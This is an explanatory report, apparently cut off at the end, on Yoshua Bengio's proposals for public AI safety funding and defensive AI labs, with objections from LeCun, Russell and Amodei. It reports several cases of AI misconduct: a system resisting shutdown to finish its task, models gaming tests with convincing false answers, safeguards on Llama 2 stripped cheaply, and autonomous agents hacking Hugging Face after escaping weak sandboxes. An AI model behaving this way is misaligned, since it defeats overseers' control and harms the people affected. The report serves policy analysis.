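# Yoshua Bengio's calls for large public investment in AI safety research

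## What Bengio asked governments to fund, and how much

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. This method of training large neural networks on data underlies today's advanced AI. Bengio spent decades working to make such systems more capable, but he wrote in TIME that his perspective "completely changed" in January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was worried less by the chatbot itself than by how much progress private labs had already made toward human-level AI. He had once expected human-level AI to be a few decades to a century away, but by July 2023 he expected it within a few years to a couple of decades.

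That summer he began asking governments for money as well as laws. He wanted them to fund research on making AI safe and defenses against dangerous AI, on a scale he likened to the space program. Non-profit labs, independent of companies and of any single government, would do much of the work. In November 2023 he also became chair of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence. TIME reported in September 2024 that the review had brought together 75 experts.

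### Safety research, misalignment and rogue AI

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research covers how to make them behave as intended and how to assess and govern their risks. The difference matters for funding because progress in capabilities does not automatically bring progress in safety. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) listed problems that they thought greater capability alone was unlikely to solve. Researchers could not yet explain how large models reach their outputs or predict how they would act in unfamiliar situations. Developers often discovered a model's abilities only during training, or well after release. A more capable model can also exploit weaknesses in the tests meant to check it, for example by producing false but convincing answers. The list also included problems beyond catastrophic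 risk, such as reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations AI affects.

Many of these problems stem from misalignment, a gap between what people want from an AI system and what it pursues. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to the US Senate, Bengio compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. A company that hires another cannot write down every circumstance that might arise, so the contractor can keep to the letter of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. Small harms are already visible, as when a chatbot insults a user or a vision system recognizes Black people's faces less reliably than other people's. Bengio feared that the same loopholes would become catastrophic in a system more capable than people, because people tend to close a loophole only after something has exploited it.

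Bengio used "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals. A criminal or a hostile state could give it those goals deliberately, or they could arise by accident. For example, a system given a task may work out that it can't finish if someone turns it off, and so resist being turned off. Countermeasures are defenses against rogue AI and against people who use AI to do harm. He eventually included safe AI systems built for defense among these countermeasures.

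### The three recommendations of July 2023

Bengio presented his program to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 25 July 2023, testifying alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his written testimony, he introduced three recommendations by listing four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match people's intentions, how much intellectual power it has, and how far its actions can reach into the world.

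Bengio first asked for regulation, with mandatory standards, independent audits and, for systems with dangerous capabilities, restrictions or bans backed by criminal law. He wanted AI to face stricter scrutiny than drugs, transport and nuclear power do.

Second, he asked for a large increase in worldwide research on AI safety and governance. He wanted this research to be open, so that regulators and scientists everywhere could use it, and to focus on protecting human rights and democracy. The first recommendation depended on this research, because writing a sound safety standard for a system requires knowing how to test it.

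The third was research on countermeasures, which Bengio wanted because no regulation would be perfect. Some of this research would be secret, and he told the senators that only "trusted parties" should see that part, according to the transcript of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He proposed a network of highly secure labs, ideally non-profit and non-governmental, in several countries under multilateral oversight.

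Only the second and third recommendations are requests for research money. Open safety research can be funded through ordinary university grants. Countermeasures need secure buildings, staff with security clearances and close ties to national security agencies, so a government could fund one generously and neglect the other. In the same testimony, Bengio also asked for more public money for "AI for good", meaning applications in medicine or climate science that private investors neglect. That request concerns the benefits of AI and should not be counted as safety funding.

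Amodei made a much narrower request at the same hearing. He asked Congress to fund research on measuring what AI systems can do, and named two recipients: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power.

### How the request changed after July

Nine days later, Bengio restated the program for the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) combined the two research items into one recommendation for "massive investments" of two kinds. Academic labs would receive more money, faster, for open work on safety and governance. Classified work on countermeasures would go to non-profit labs that governments mostly funded but did not run. Bengio also gave more detail on why the classified work would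 be expensive. The labs would need enough money to pool costly computing infrastructure and attract talent, competing with AI companies for both.

Even then, Bengio considered diplomacy more urgent than funding, telling the committee that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China on common principles for managing AI risks.

In October 2023 an interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*, brought the idea of a defensive institution to a wider public. Its headline included his call for "a humanity defense organization". *Managing AI Risks* appeared the same month. Its two dozen authors included Andrew Yao, a Chinese Turing Award winner, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper contained the only numerical fraction in this series of requests.

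In December, Bengio explicitly ranked research second to proof of safety. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for Senator Chuck Schumer's closed forum on AI "doomsday scenarios", Bengio (2023) primarily recommended that any developer building AI capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous would have to demonstrate its safety before fully training and deploying it, much as a drug company must prove a drug safe. He then asked for urgent work on alignment and on aligned AI systems that could help defend people against dangerous ones. Several government-funded non-profit labs in different liberal democracies would build these systems, so that no single failure or takeover would leave everyone else defenseless.

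Bengio argued that if companies carried the burden of proof, they would have a strong incentive to pay for safety research themselves. On that view, a law imposing the burden could replace some public funding. But a company has little reason to pay for defenses against somebody else's rogue AI, and he kept asking governments to fund those defenses.

In *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, an essay in the Harvard Data Science Review, Bengio (2024) again called for national regulation, international agreements, public investment in safety research and classified investment in defensive AI. He described the classified part more narrowly than at the Senate hearing in July 2023, when "countermeasures" could have meant almost any protection, including cybersecurity. In the essay, the money was for designing aligned AI systems that can safely protect people from bad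 actors and uncontrolled AI. That is more ambitious, and probably more expensive, because it requires building advanced AI as well as guarding against it.

Much of his other writing in 2024 concerned whether the danger was real. In a blog essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he revisited the arguments about catastrophic risk after a year of debating them. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) told a security audience that if an AI were far more capable than people, whoever set its goals could exploit its power.

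### The size of the request

In his July, August and December 2023 statements, Bengio used comparisons rather than naming a sum, and the comparisons do not all imply the same amount.

Bengio's best-known request is in the summary of his Senate testimony, where he called for major investments "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies". Near the end of the testimony, he asked governments to commit substantial additional resources "inspired by efforts such as space exploration or nuclear fusion", and praised the United Kingdom's AI task force as a good way to start. This wording is looser, because "inspired by" may refer only to the spirit of those efforts and not to the amount spent. Fusion is also a much weaker benchmark than the moon landings, since governments have funded it over many decades at a fraction of Apollo's yearly cost. Bengio did not name the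 Manhattan Project in the testimony, though it often comes up in discussions of his request. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, cited it along with the moon landing as proof that "we know how to do big things".

In his spoken testimony, Bengio used a different measure. In his opening statement he asked for additional resources "at least as much as we are collectively globally investing" in making AI more capable, which means at least a dollar for safety for every dollar for capabilities. He repeated the point when Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. In that answer, he said the money would cover hardware safeguards, cybersecurity and national security, and would come through incentives to companies as well as direct investment in non-profit organizations. Governments would therefore not have to match the whole AI industry's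 spending from taxes.

The third measure comes from *Managing AI Risks*, in which Bengio and his co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to these organizations' funding for capabilities. *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024 (University of Oxford, 2024), which kept the one-third request.

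The one-third rule gives safety less than parity would. In a $300 million research budget, parity means $150 million each for safety and capabilities, while one-third means $100 million for safety and $200 million for everything else. The paper's word "comparable" fits that split only in a loose sense, or if a good part of the $200 million goes to something other than capabilities. The one-third rule also applies to each funder's own budget, whereas Bengio's parity was a worldwide total, so some countries and companies could make up for others that spent less.

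In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), Deborah Stine of the US Congressional Research Service put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo at about $98 billion over fourteen, both in 2008 dollars. Consumer prices have since risen by roughly half, so the totals today are near $34 billion and $150 billion. The Apollo figure depends heavily on the method. Casey Dreier used an index of aerospace costs in *An Improved Cost Analysis of the Apollo Program* (2022) and arrived at $257 billion in 2020 dollars, which is well over $300 billion now.

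Comparing these with parity requires a figure for capabilities spending. Russell, objecting at the hearing to relying on public money, said that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups that aim at human-level AI. He presented this as a rough number he had seen, and it may well be too high for 2023. The first three rows below use his figure, which is equivalent to $120 billion a year.

| Yardstick | Implied safety spending per year |
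|---|---|
| Spending parity | $120 billion |
| One-third of R&D budgets, capabilities spending unchanged | $60 billion |
| One-third of R&D budgets, total spending unchanged | $40 billion |
| Apollo, yearly average in today's dollars | $11 billion to $23 billion |
| Manhattan Project, yearly average in today's dollars | $7 billion |
| Apollo's peak year, as a share of the 2023 US economy | $110 billion |

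Measured in dollars, the parity request is about five to eleven times as large as the space-program comparison, although Bengio made both on the same day. Most of the gap disappears when spending is measured as a share of the economy, as in the last row. Stine found that Apollo in its peak year took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product, and the same share of the 2023 economy is roughly $110 billion. A government that read "on par with the space program" as the same share of GDP would therefore spend close to parity, while one that read it as the same purchasing power could spend a tenth or a fifth of that. It is unclear from the testimony which reading Bengio intended.

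Apollo's budget rose, peaked and ended, whereas parity has no ceiling. If companies double what they spend on capabilities, safety spending must double too, whether or not researchers have twice as many useful projects to propose. Both ratios also depend on what counts as safety research. Bengio wrote in December 2023 that solving alignment would have "tremendous commercial value", because customers want systems that follow instructions. A company could therefore report meeting the one-third target by counting much of its ordinary product work as safety research. Neither the testimony nor the 2023 version of *Managing AI Risks* contains an accounting rule that would prevent this.

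## The case for spending on this scale, and the objections

Spending parity and the space-program comparison make sense only if the danger is very large and money can reduce it. Bengio's argument begins with timing. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He did not expect progress to stop at the human level, because computers have advantages over brains. For example, copies of an AI system can exchange trillions of learned parameters over a fast connection, while people share knowledge through language at a few bits per second. The early end of the range worried him most, since governments may need years or decades to put laws and treaties in place.

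Nobody can yet guarantee that such a system would do what its makers intend. In his 2024 essay on the arguments against AI safety, Bengio extended his comparison with contracts, arguing that loopholes matter most when an AI's main goal conflicts with its safety rule, because a capable system will then probably find an interpretation of the rule that allows what it was meant to forbid. Safeguards on existing models were also weak. Bengio told Schumer's forum in December 2023 that removing the protections from Meta's Llama 2 took little effort and a few hundred dollars.

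Bengio thought laws would help but would not stop every dangerous AI system, because some people ignore rules. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether countermeasures were within human reach. Bengio replied that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100", according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. He referred to "my calculations" but did not show them, so the figure is an informed guess.

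Bengio thought a second line of defense was worth paying for because so much was at stake and some dangerous systems would probably evade the law. To illustrate the stakes, he borrowed a comparison from the journalist Kelsey Piper in his written testimony: if experts disagreed as much about whether a plane would land safely as they do about AI's risks, nobody would let it take off, even though a plane carries 200 people rather than 8 billion.

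### The risk formula

Bengio's FAQ includes a formula for the risk of catastrophe if governments carry on as they are:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

Each term is the probability of one statement, assuming no relevant change in society or regulation:

- PA: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- PB: if A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
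- PC: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- PD: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defenses will still prevent a catastrophe.

The middle part of the formula is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio gave no values himself, but invited experts to choose their own and suggested averaging the results.

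Suppose PA = 0.5, PB = 0.5, PC = 0.4 and PD = 0.6. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 0.7. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14, or 14%. If better defenses raise PD to 0.8, the risk halves to 0.07. The simplest case for countermeasures is that they reduce the risk even if they do nothing to prevent a rogue AI from appearing.

The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true, but they may not be, since the carelessness that allowed one would probably allow the other. With the same numbers, the risk is 10% if C happens only when B does, and 18% if the two never happen together. The formula also uses one value of PD for both, although stopping a terrorist's AI and stopping one that has escaped its developer may require different defenses. It leaves out a superhuman AI that only a giant company or a state could build, because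 A refers to a cost that a midsize company can afford.

To set a budget, a government would also need to know how large the loss would be and how much each dollar raises PD. Suppose a catastrophe would cost one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion, and parity would cost $120 billion a year for ten years, or $1.2 trillion. With the numbers above, parity would pay for itself if it raised PD from 0.60 to about 0.63.

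That result changes if regulation works as well as Bengio estimated it could. A rogue AI would then be 100 times less likely, and the risk in the example would fall from 14% to 0.14%. Even perfect defenses would prevent an expected loss of only $140 billion, far less than parity would cost. The case for parity would have to depend on a much larger loss, such as human extinction, or on doubt that governments will ever pass and enforce rules that effective. Bengio had both in mind, but the calculation implies that countermeasures are worth most where regulation is weakest.

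### Is the danger too speculative?

Yann LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, rejects the premise that AI poses an existential threat. While he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he called such fears "preposterous" and likened them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported.

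Bengio's argument does not require machines to have human instincts, because an AI could resist being turned off to finish its task or because a person had told it to preserve itself. In the 2024 essay, Bengio agreed that future systems may be quite unlike people and saw this as a reason for caution.

LeCun has not changed his mind. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face without a person directing them. When Forlini (2026) asked him about this and other recent incidents for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. Later in October he told an audience in Seoul that AI takeover was science fiction. He said AI advances gradually, field by field, and that building it under proper safety standards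 is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that LeCun, like him, thought human-level AI could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. They disagree about whether controlling it is ordinary engineering. Jets are safe because engineers know which tests a jet must pass, and Bengio objects that nobody knows the equivalent tests for a superhuman AI. If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, the remedy is better security, which should cost far less than a space program. But that would still be safety work, and one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to do it.

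LeCun's own remarks in Seoul give grounds to question his claim that AI progress will be gradual. He said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development. Those skills are central to AI research. Bengio had argued in 2024 that an AI would only need to do AI research as well as the best people to become dangerous, even if it lacked other human abilities. Its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and progress might then stop being gradual.

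Others accept that the danger is possible but compare Bengio's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on any probability, however small. Bengio answered that the probabilities were not tiny, and cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He conceded that such a poll can't determine policy by itself, since it records intuitions about something that has never happened. The comparison with Pascal still fails at 5%, because the loss need not be infinite to justify spending, but the survey is much weaker support for any particular sum.

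### Present harms and premature rules

Some people asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe, arguing that it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as a lending algorithm that discriminates against people of color because of biased training data. Bengio saw no need to choose between the two, and pointed out in the FAQ that droughts today are no reason to ignore future sea-level rise. He also thought that publicity about extinction had done more than any earlier campaign to speed up political discussion of AI regulation, and that the same audits, tests and oversight would help address both present and future harms.

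This reply works better for regulation than for research funding. An auditor who tests a model for dangerous abilities can also test it for discrimination, but a classified lab working on defenses against rogue AI does little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. Bengio meant the open research in his second recommendation to protect human rights and democracy as well, so the objection applies mainly to his third recommendation, on countermeasures.

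Another objection is that safety work can't come before the technology, just as nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio once held this view. By June 2023, with more than 100 million people using ChatGPT, he thought AI was past that stage. He added that people had proposed controls on atomic power as early as the 1910s, and that international rules on biological agents don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen. Governments could likewise require licenses, audits and reports on dangerous abilities without knowing how a superhuman AI would work.

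A safety method developed for one kind of AI may not work on another, which makes spending on research harder to defend. Bengio guessed that superhuman AI would be a large neural network like those of 2023, with further training to reason and plan. If so, experiments on existing models should remain useful. LeCun expects the next advances, at least in robotics, to require a completely new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what will happen next. On his view, much of the money would go to studying the wrong kind of system. Bengio's preference for many labs trying different approaches is partly a hedge against this.

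### Russell's and Amodei's alternatives

The other two witnesses in July 2023 agreed with Bengio that the danger was serious, but each had a different idea of how to pay for safety.

Stuart Russell told the senators that no government agency would be able to match the resources going into AI. He put them at $10 billion a month, or $120 billion a year, and said this was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in the United States.

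Russell's written testimony implies a lower figure, $80 billion a year. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) cited the investor Ian Hogarth, who had counted eight organizations raising $20 billion in the first three months of 2023. Both figures measure money raised, which companies may spend over several years and not only on research, so parity in 2023 might have cost less than either.

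Russell wanted the money to come from the companies. Regulators would ban AI systems from certain behavior, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. If a system broke a rule, the company would have to withdraw it until the company could show that the violation would never happen again. Since a long withdrawal could put a company out of business, each would have a strong reason to find out how its systems work, or to redesign them so that it could.

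This has an advantage over a public budget because the incentive grows with the industry and acts on the people who know the systems best. Congress would not have to approve $120 billion or decide which projects to fund. Bengio agreed with much of this, and by December he was asking that companies prove their systems safe before release, which would put similar pressure on them.

Still, a recall comes after the system is in use, perhaps too late if the harm is irreversible. It also works badly for models whose parameters anyone can download. Amodei said at the hearing that a company can monitor a model it runs itself and cut off a user who abuses it, but loses that control once copies are public. A company under pressure may also suppress the forbidden behavior without learning what caused it, which would satisfy a weak regulator but leave the model poorly understood.

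Russell acknowledged some of these limits, writing that the safety methods he had listed would not stop criminals or hostile states from deliberately using unsafe AI. He proposed changing computers so that they refuse to run any program without proof that it is safe, which he called a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users. He also wanted governments to spend much more on safety research, which foundations and private individuals mostly funded at the time. His disagreement with Bengio was therefore more about whether governments could ever be the main funder than about whether they should pay.

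Dario Amodei wanted public money mainly for measuring what AI systems can do. He argued that regulators who can't measure a danger will end up as a "rubber stamp". His company, Anthropic, had spent six months on a study that few regulators could have run themselves, working with biosecurity experts to learn whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that the models could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and Amodei expected models to fill in all of them within two or three years.

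Measurement is the easiest of the three requests to defend. It would probably cost a tiny fraction of what parity would, and both Russell's recalls and Bengio's licenses depend on it, since a regulator has to detect forbidden behavior before punishing it. But measurement only finds dangers, and Amodei left most of the work of removing them to the companies. He also expected the tests to sometimes pass systems that later turned out to be unsafe.

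In Bengio's formula, recalls and testing mainly reduce PC, the chance that someone sets off a misaligned AI, and to some extent PB. They do little to raise PD, the chance of coming through safely if someone builds a rogue AI anyway. A government that trusts its regulators could reasonably start with Amodei's tests and Russell's recalls, and spend on countermeasures only what seems necessary to cover the remaining risk. Bengio wanted countermeasures because of that risk, but it may not justify spending at parity.

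### Can money buy progress?

Even if the danger justifies the expense, a larger budget may not produce much more safety. Bengio told the senators that nobody yet knew how to build the defenses he wanted, so he asked for several approaches at once. Safety researchers have no agreed test for whether a superhuman AI would remain under control, whereas Apollo's engineers could tell whether a rocket had reached orbit.

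AI safety researchers are scarce, and a sudden increase in funding could raise their salaries faster than their numbers. But new people could come from neighboring fields. Stuart Russell pointed to one, formal verification, in which researchers prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. That field was well established in 2023 but overlapped little with AI research. Grants could help connect the two fields, although training people to work on unfamiliar problems takes years.

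Some safety work also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Russell listed this method among the approaches to safe AI, and it reduced the number of racist answers and dangerous instructions that ChatGPT gave. It also made ChatGPT a better product, which helped attract the investment that worried Bengio. Defensive AI carries a greater risk of this kind, because a lab has to build a powerful system to defend against one. Bengio acknowledged in December 2023 that without progress on control, such work could start a race and create the danger it was meant to prevent.

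Research has made other dangerous technologies safer. Russell told the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that nuclear designers once had to show that a reactor would have no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, a standard that had since risen to one in 10 million years. He credited the improvement to a scientific understanding of materials and designs, and said that the understanding of AI was still in its infancy. Research funding can help build that understanding. But nuclear designers knew which accident they had to prevent and could estimate how often it would happen, which AI safety researchers can't yet do for a loss of control.

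Timing matters as much as the amount. In 2024 Bengio argued that the world had enough resources for both safety and capabilities research if the effort began at once, because the answers are needed before human-level AI is built. A large budget that came late might achieve little, since new researchers need years of training and experiments take time. This supports starting soon more strongly than it supports starting at parity with capabilities spending. A government could first pay for tests and for training researchers, then increase the budget as those researchers produced projects worth funding.

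## Who should do the research: independent labs, companies or governments

Bengio wanted public money for open safety research to go to university labs, a conventional choice. Countermeasures were a harder case because secret work on very powerful AI could do great harm in the wrong hands. He addressed that case in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), which the Journal of Democracy published two months after his Senate testimony.

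### The proposed network

Bengio began with threats that people could not counter without help. He imagined armies of AI "trolls" that study each person they want to influence, and cyberattacks by millions of viruses coordinated in ways no human team could devise. He reasoned that defenders facing an enemy smarter than people would want AI that is also smarter than people. The independent non-profit labs, spread across several democracies, would build it.

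The labs would share their defensive methods with one another but keep many of them from everyone else. If they published a defense, an attacker or a rogue AI with access to the internet could study it and find a way around it. Bengio also wanted the labs to keep secret any discovery that made AI more capable. He expected rogue AIs to draw on the latest published research, so labs that held back their advances could stay ahead of them. The labs would pass any safe applications they found, for instance in medicine, to universities and companies.

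Bengio proposed a multilateral umbrella organization above the labs. It would coordinate their work, set safety and governance standards, and perhaps pool computing power and part of the funding. The rules would forbid the labs from using AI to seek military or economic dominance, but the labs would still work closely with national security agencies, which would help deploy the defenses. The organization would also deal with a body representing all countries, since even nondemocratic ones would need some of the safety methods. Bengio suggested a link to the United Nations, partly to keep a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of the Global South.

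Bengio left the membership open. Two possible starting groups came up in an exchange at the July 2023 Senate hearing: the G7 and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In his August statement to the National AI Advisory Committee, he wrote "maybe Five Eyes" and noted that partners would bring in AI talent from outside the United States. In December he was more specific about oversight, suggesting a board that included civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries or the international community.

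Bengio wanted public money and democratic oversight without government management. Independent management offers less protection if only one government provides the money. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the US government from 1943 to 2006, and the laboratory designed nuclear weapons throughout. As a safeguard, Bengio wanted several democracies to negotiate the funding so that they could jointly rule out such a mission.

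### Why several labs rather than one center

A few months earlier, in his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio had favored a more centralized approach. He wanted neutral international organizations to control the most powerful AI, under something like a combination of the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear facilities, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, scales it up and gets an AI far more powerful than all others. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite", so he wanted them to be highly ethical and trained in rigorous procedures, with a committee making the important decisions.

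A well-guarded center would address that worry, but by September Bengio was more concerned about what would happen if the center failed. He wanted to avoid a single point of failure, meaning one lab, company or state whose error, capture or collapse would leave no one able to respond. If one lab in a network lost control of its AI, or one member country ceased to be a democracy, the others would have AI of similar power. He also thought research went faster when groups tried different approaches and built on one another's results, as the few labs behind the early advances in deep learning had done. In a blog post introducing the article, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he wrote that the plan depended on strong democratic governance and on avoiding both a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power.

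The change was one of emphasis, since the FAQ already referred to multiple organizations and the network kept a central body. But having more labs makes an accident more likely, though it also makes it more likely that a comparable AI is left to respond. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and the labs' failures are independent. With one lab, there is a 10% chance of an accident that leaves no comparable AI to respond. With five labs, the chance of at least one accident rises to 41%, but the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000.

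That trade-off is worthwhile only if the remaining labs can contain the accident. An attacker may have the advantage, as when a new pathogen spreads before anyone has a vaccine. Bengio wrote in the FAQ that he would not trust defensive AI alone as a "silver bullet".

The failures may not be independent either. Labs that share their training methods may also share a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, all five fail together, and the risk is back at 10%. Bengio wanted the labs to pursue diverse approaches, which would help, but he also wanted them to share their progress so that none fell far behind. The article doesn't say how to balance the two. Sharing also makes theft easier, since a spy can steal the shared work from whichever lab has the weakest security.

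### Against companies

Bengio granted that a for-profit organization could probably raise money faster and from several competing sources, but he objected that its investors would expect rising revenue and push for a larger market share. This pressure would give the company a reason to hide important discoveries from its rivals, which would slow progress on countermeasures. A company that got far enough ahead could also become a single point of failure.

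He also argued that the market favors the more dangerous product, because an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses than one that can. Consistent with this, the OpenAI systems that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were autonomous agents, which companies have a strong commercial reason to build. In his September 2026 speech at the UN Security Council, he said that the leading companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but described themselves as locked in a race.

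Some people who have worked at the companies agree with him. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He did not attribute this to bad management at one company, and he thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

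Regulation such as Russell's recall rules could give companies more reason to research how to make their own products safe. Bengio's objection to companies doing this work is therefore weaker for product safety than for countermeasures, because even a well-regulated company would have little reason to share its best defensive methods with competitors.

### Against control by one state

Government funding also creates a conflict of interest. Bengio warned that a state might use advanced AI to gain a military or economic advantage over other countries, or against political opponents at home. A democracy that behaves well today may not last, and its collapse would endanger everyone if it alone held the strongest AI.

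Bengio thought authoritarian governments would handle such power especially badly, and used an analogy from machine learning to explain why. A system trained by maximum likelihood picks the one explanation that best fits its data, while a Bayesian system keeps every plausible explanation and weighs each by its probability. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that an AI is safe and 40% likely that it is dangerous, a ruler who acts only on the more likely explanation will switch it on, but someone who weighs both will probably wait. Bengio compared dictators to the first method and democratic decision-making to the second, because a democracy has to hear people who disagree.

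The analogy illustrates Bengio's view but is not evidence for it. Democracies have acted on a single mistaken interpretation, especially in matters they kept secret, and Bengio wanted the labs' work to be secret. His point about checks and balances applies to the labs only if somebody with access to their work is free to object.

Protecting against one danger can worsen another. The abstract of *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divides the catastrophic risks into chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists means letting fewer people have it, which gives more power to those who do. Bengio had already written in 2023 that licensing and limits on open-source release could leave a few labs with "dangerously excessive power". He therefore considered the labs'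 mission and governance crucial to the proposal.

### Could the labs create the danger?

The labs would need frontier AI of their own to outmatch a rogue AI, and Bengio called them "Frontier AI labs" in December 2023. So the plan would add several new developers of the most dangerous technology. One of them could lose control of its system, a thief could steal it, or companies could speed up for fear that a government-funded rival would overtake them.

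Bengio acknowledged much of this. He wrote in the article that defensive systems could themselves go rogue, and in December, when he warned about starting a race, he made progress on control a condition for building them. He also asked developers to prove their systems safe, a requirement that would presumably apply to the non-profit labs as well, and wanted frontier systems to have an off-switch that a regulator could trigger.

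Together these conditions imply that open research on control would come first, and that the labs would build the strongest defensive AI only once that research had succeeded. If someone who had not waited built a rogue AI before then, the labs would have to choose between leaving people undefended and using a system they did not fully trust. Bengio did not say how to judge when research on control had progressed far enough.

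Bengio's idea for a safer defender was an AI "oracle", which would answer questions but have no goals and take no actions of its own. In the FAQ he was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles. A lab could ask one to find weaknesses in a power grid's software, then leave the repairs to people. But he also recognized that a fairly simple program can turn an oracle into an agent by acting on its answers, as Auto-GPT had already done with ChatGPT. An oracle built for defense would therefore still need guarding. It might also be too slow against an attack by autonomous agents if people had to approve every step.

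### Secrecy and rival states

Outside scrutiny is one of the main ways science finds mistakes, and classified labs would lose much of it. Bengio's design would partly replace it by letting the labs see one another's work, so that researchers in another country could catch an error, and by including people from outside government on the board. To judge the work, those board members would need access to secrets and enough technical help to understand them, but Bengio didn't say how they would get either. Secrecy would also slow the research, but Bengio argued in the FAQ that rogue developers would probably have to work in secret too, with less money and fewer top scientists.

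Secrecy also makes it harder to convince rivals that the labs are peaceful. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so other countries can see what it does. Bengio proposed a similar ban on seeking military dominance but left out the openness that would let outsiders check compliance. If China saw Five Eyes countries building secret frontier AI alongside their security agencies, it might well assume they had a military purpose and do the same.

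Bengio's answer was talks with China, which he had put ahead of funding in August 2023. He wanted China and the United States to promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other militarily or to destabilize each other's government or economy. Other countries would then join the agreement, and those in the Global South would have a reason to sign if they received some of the benefits of AI.

An agreement reached before the labs opened would make them less threatening, but Bengio did not explain how China could verify the promises without seeing classified work. He later recalled a discouraging precedent, the 1946 American offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year. The Soviet Union objected partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. A coalition that asked China to accept its lead in defensive AI would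 face a similar objection.

### OpenAI and the drift of non-profits

OpenAI's history shows that rising costs can lead a non-profit to compromise its mission. It began in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a return. Donors gave it roughly $130 million, far less than it needed for computing. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them capped returns, while the non-profit's board remained in charge.

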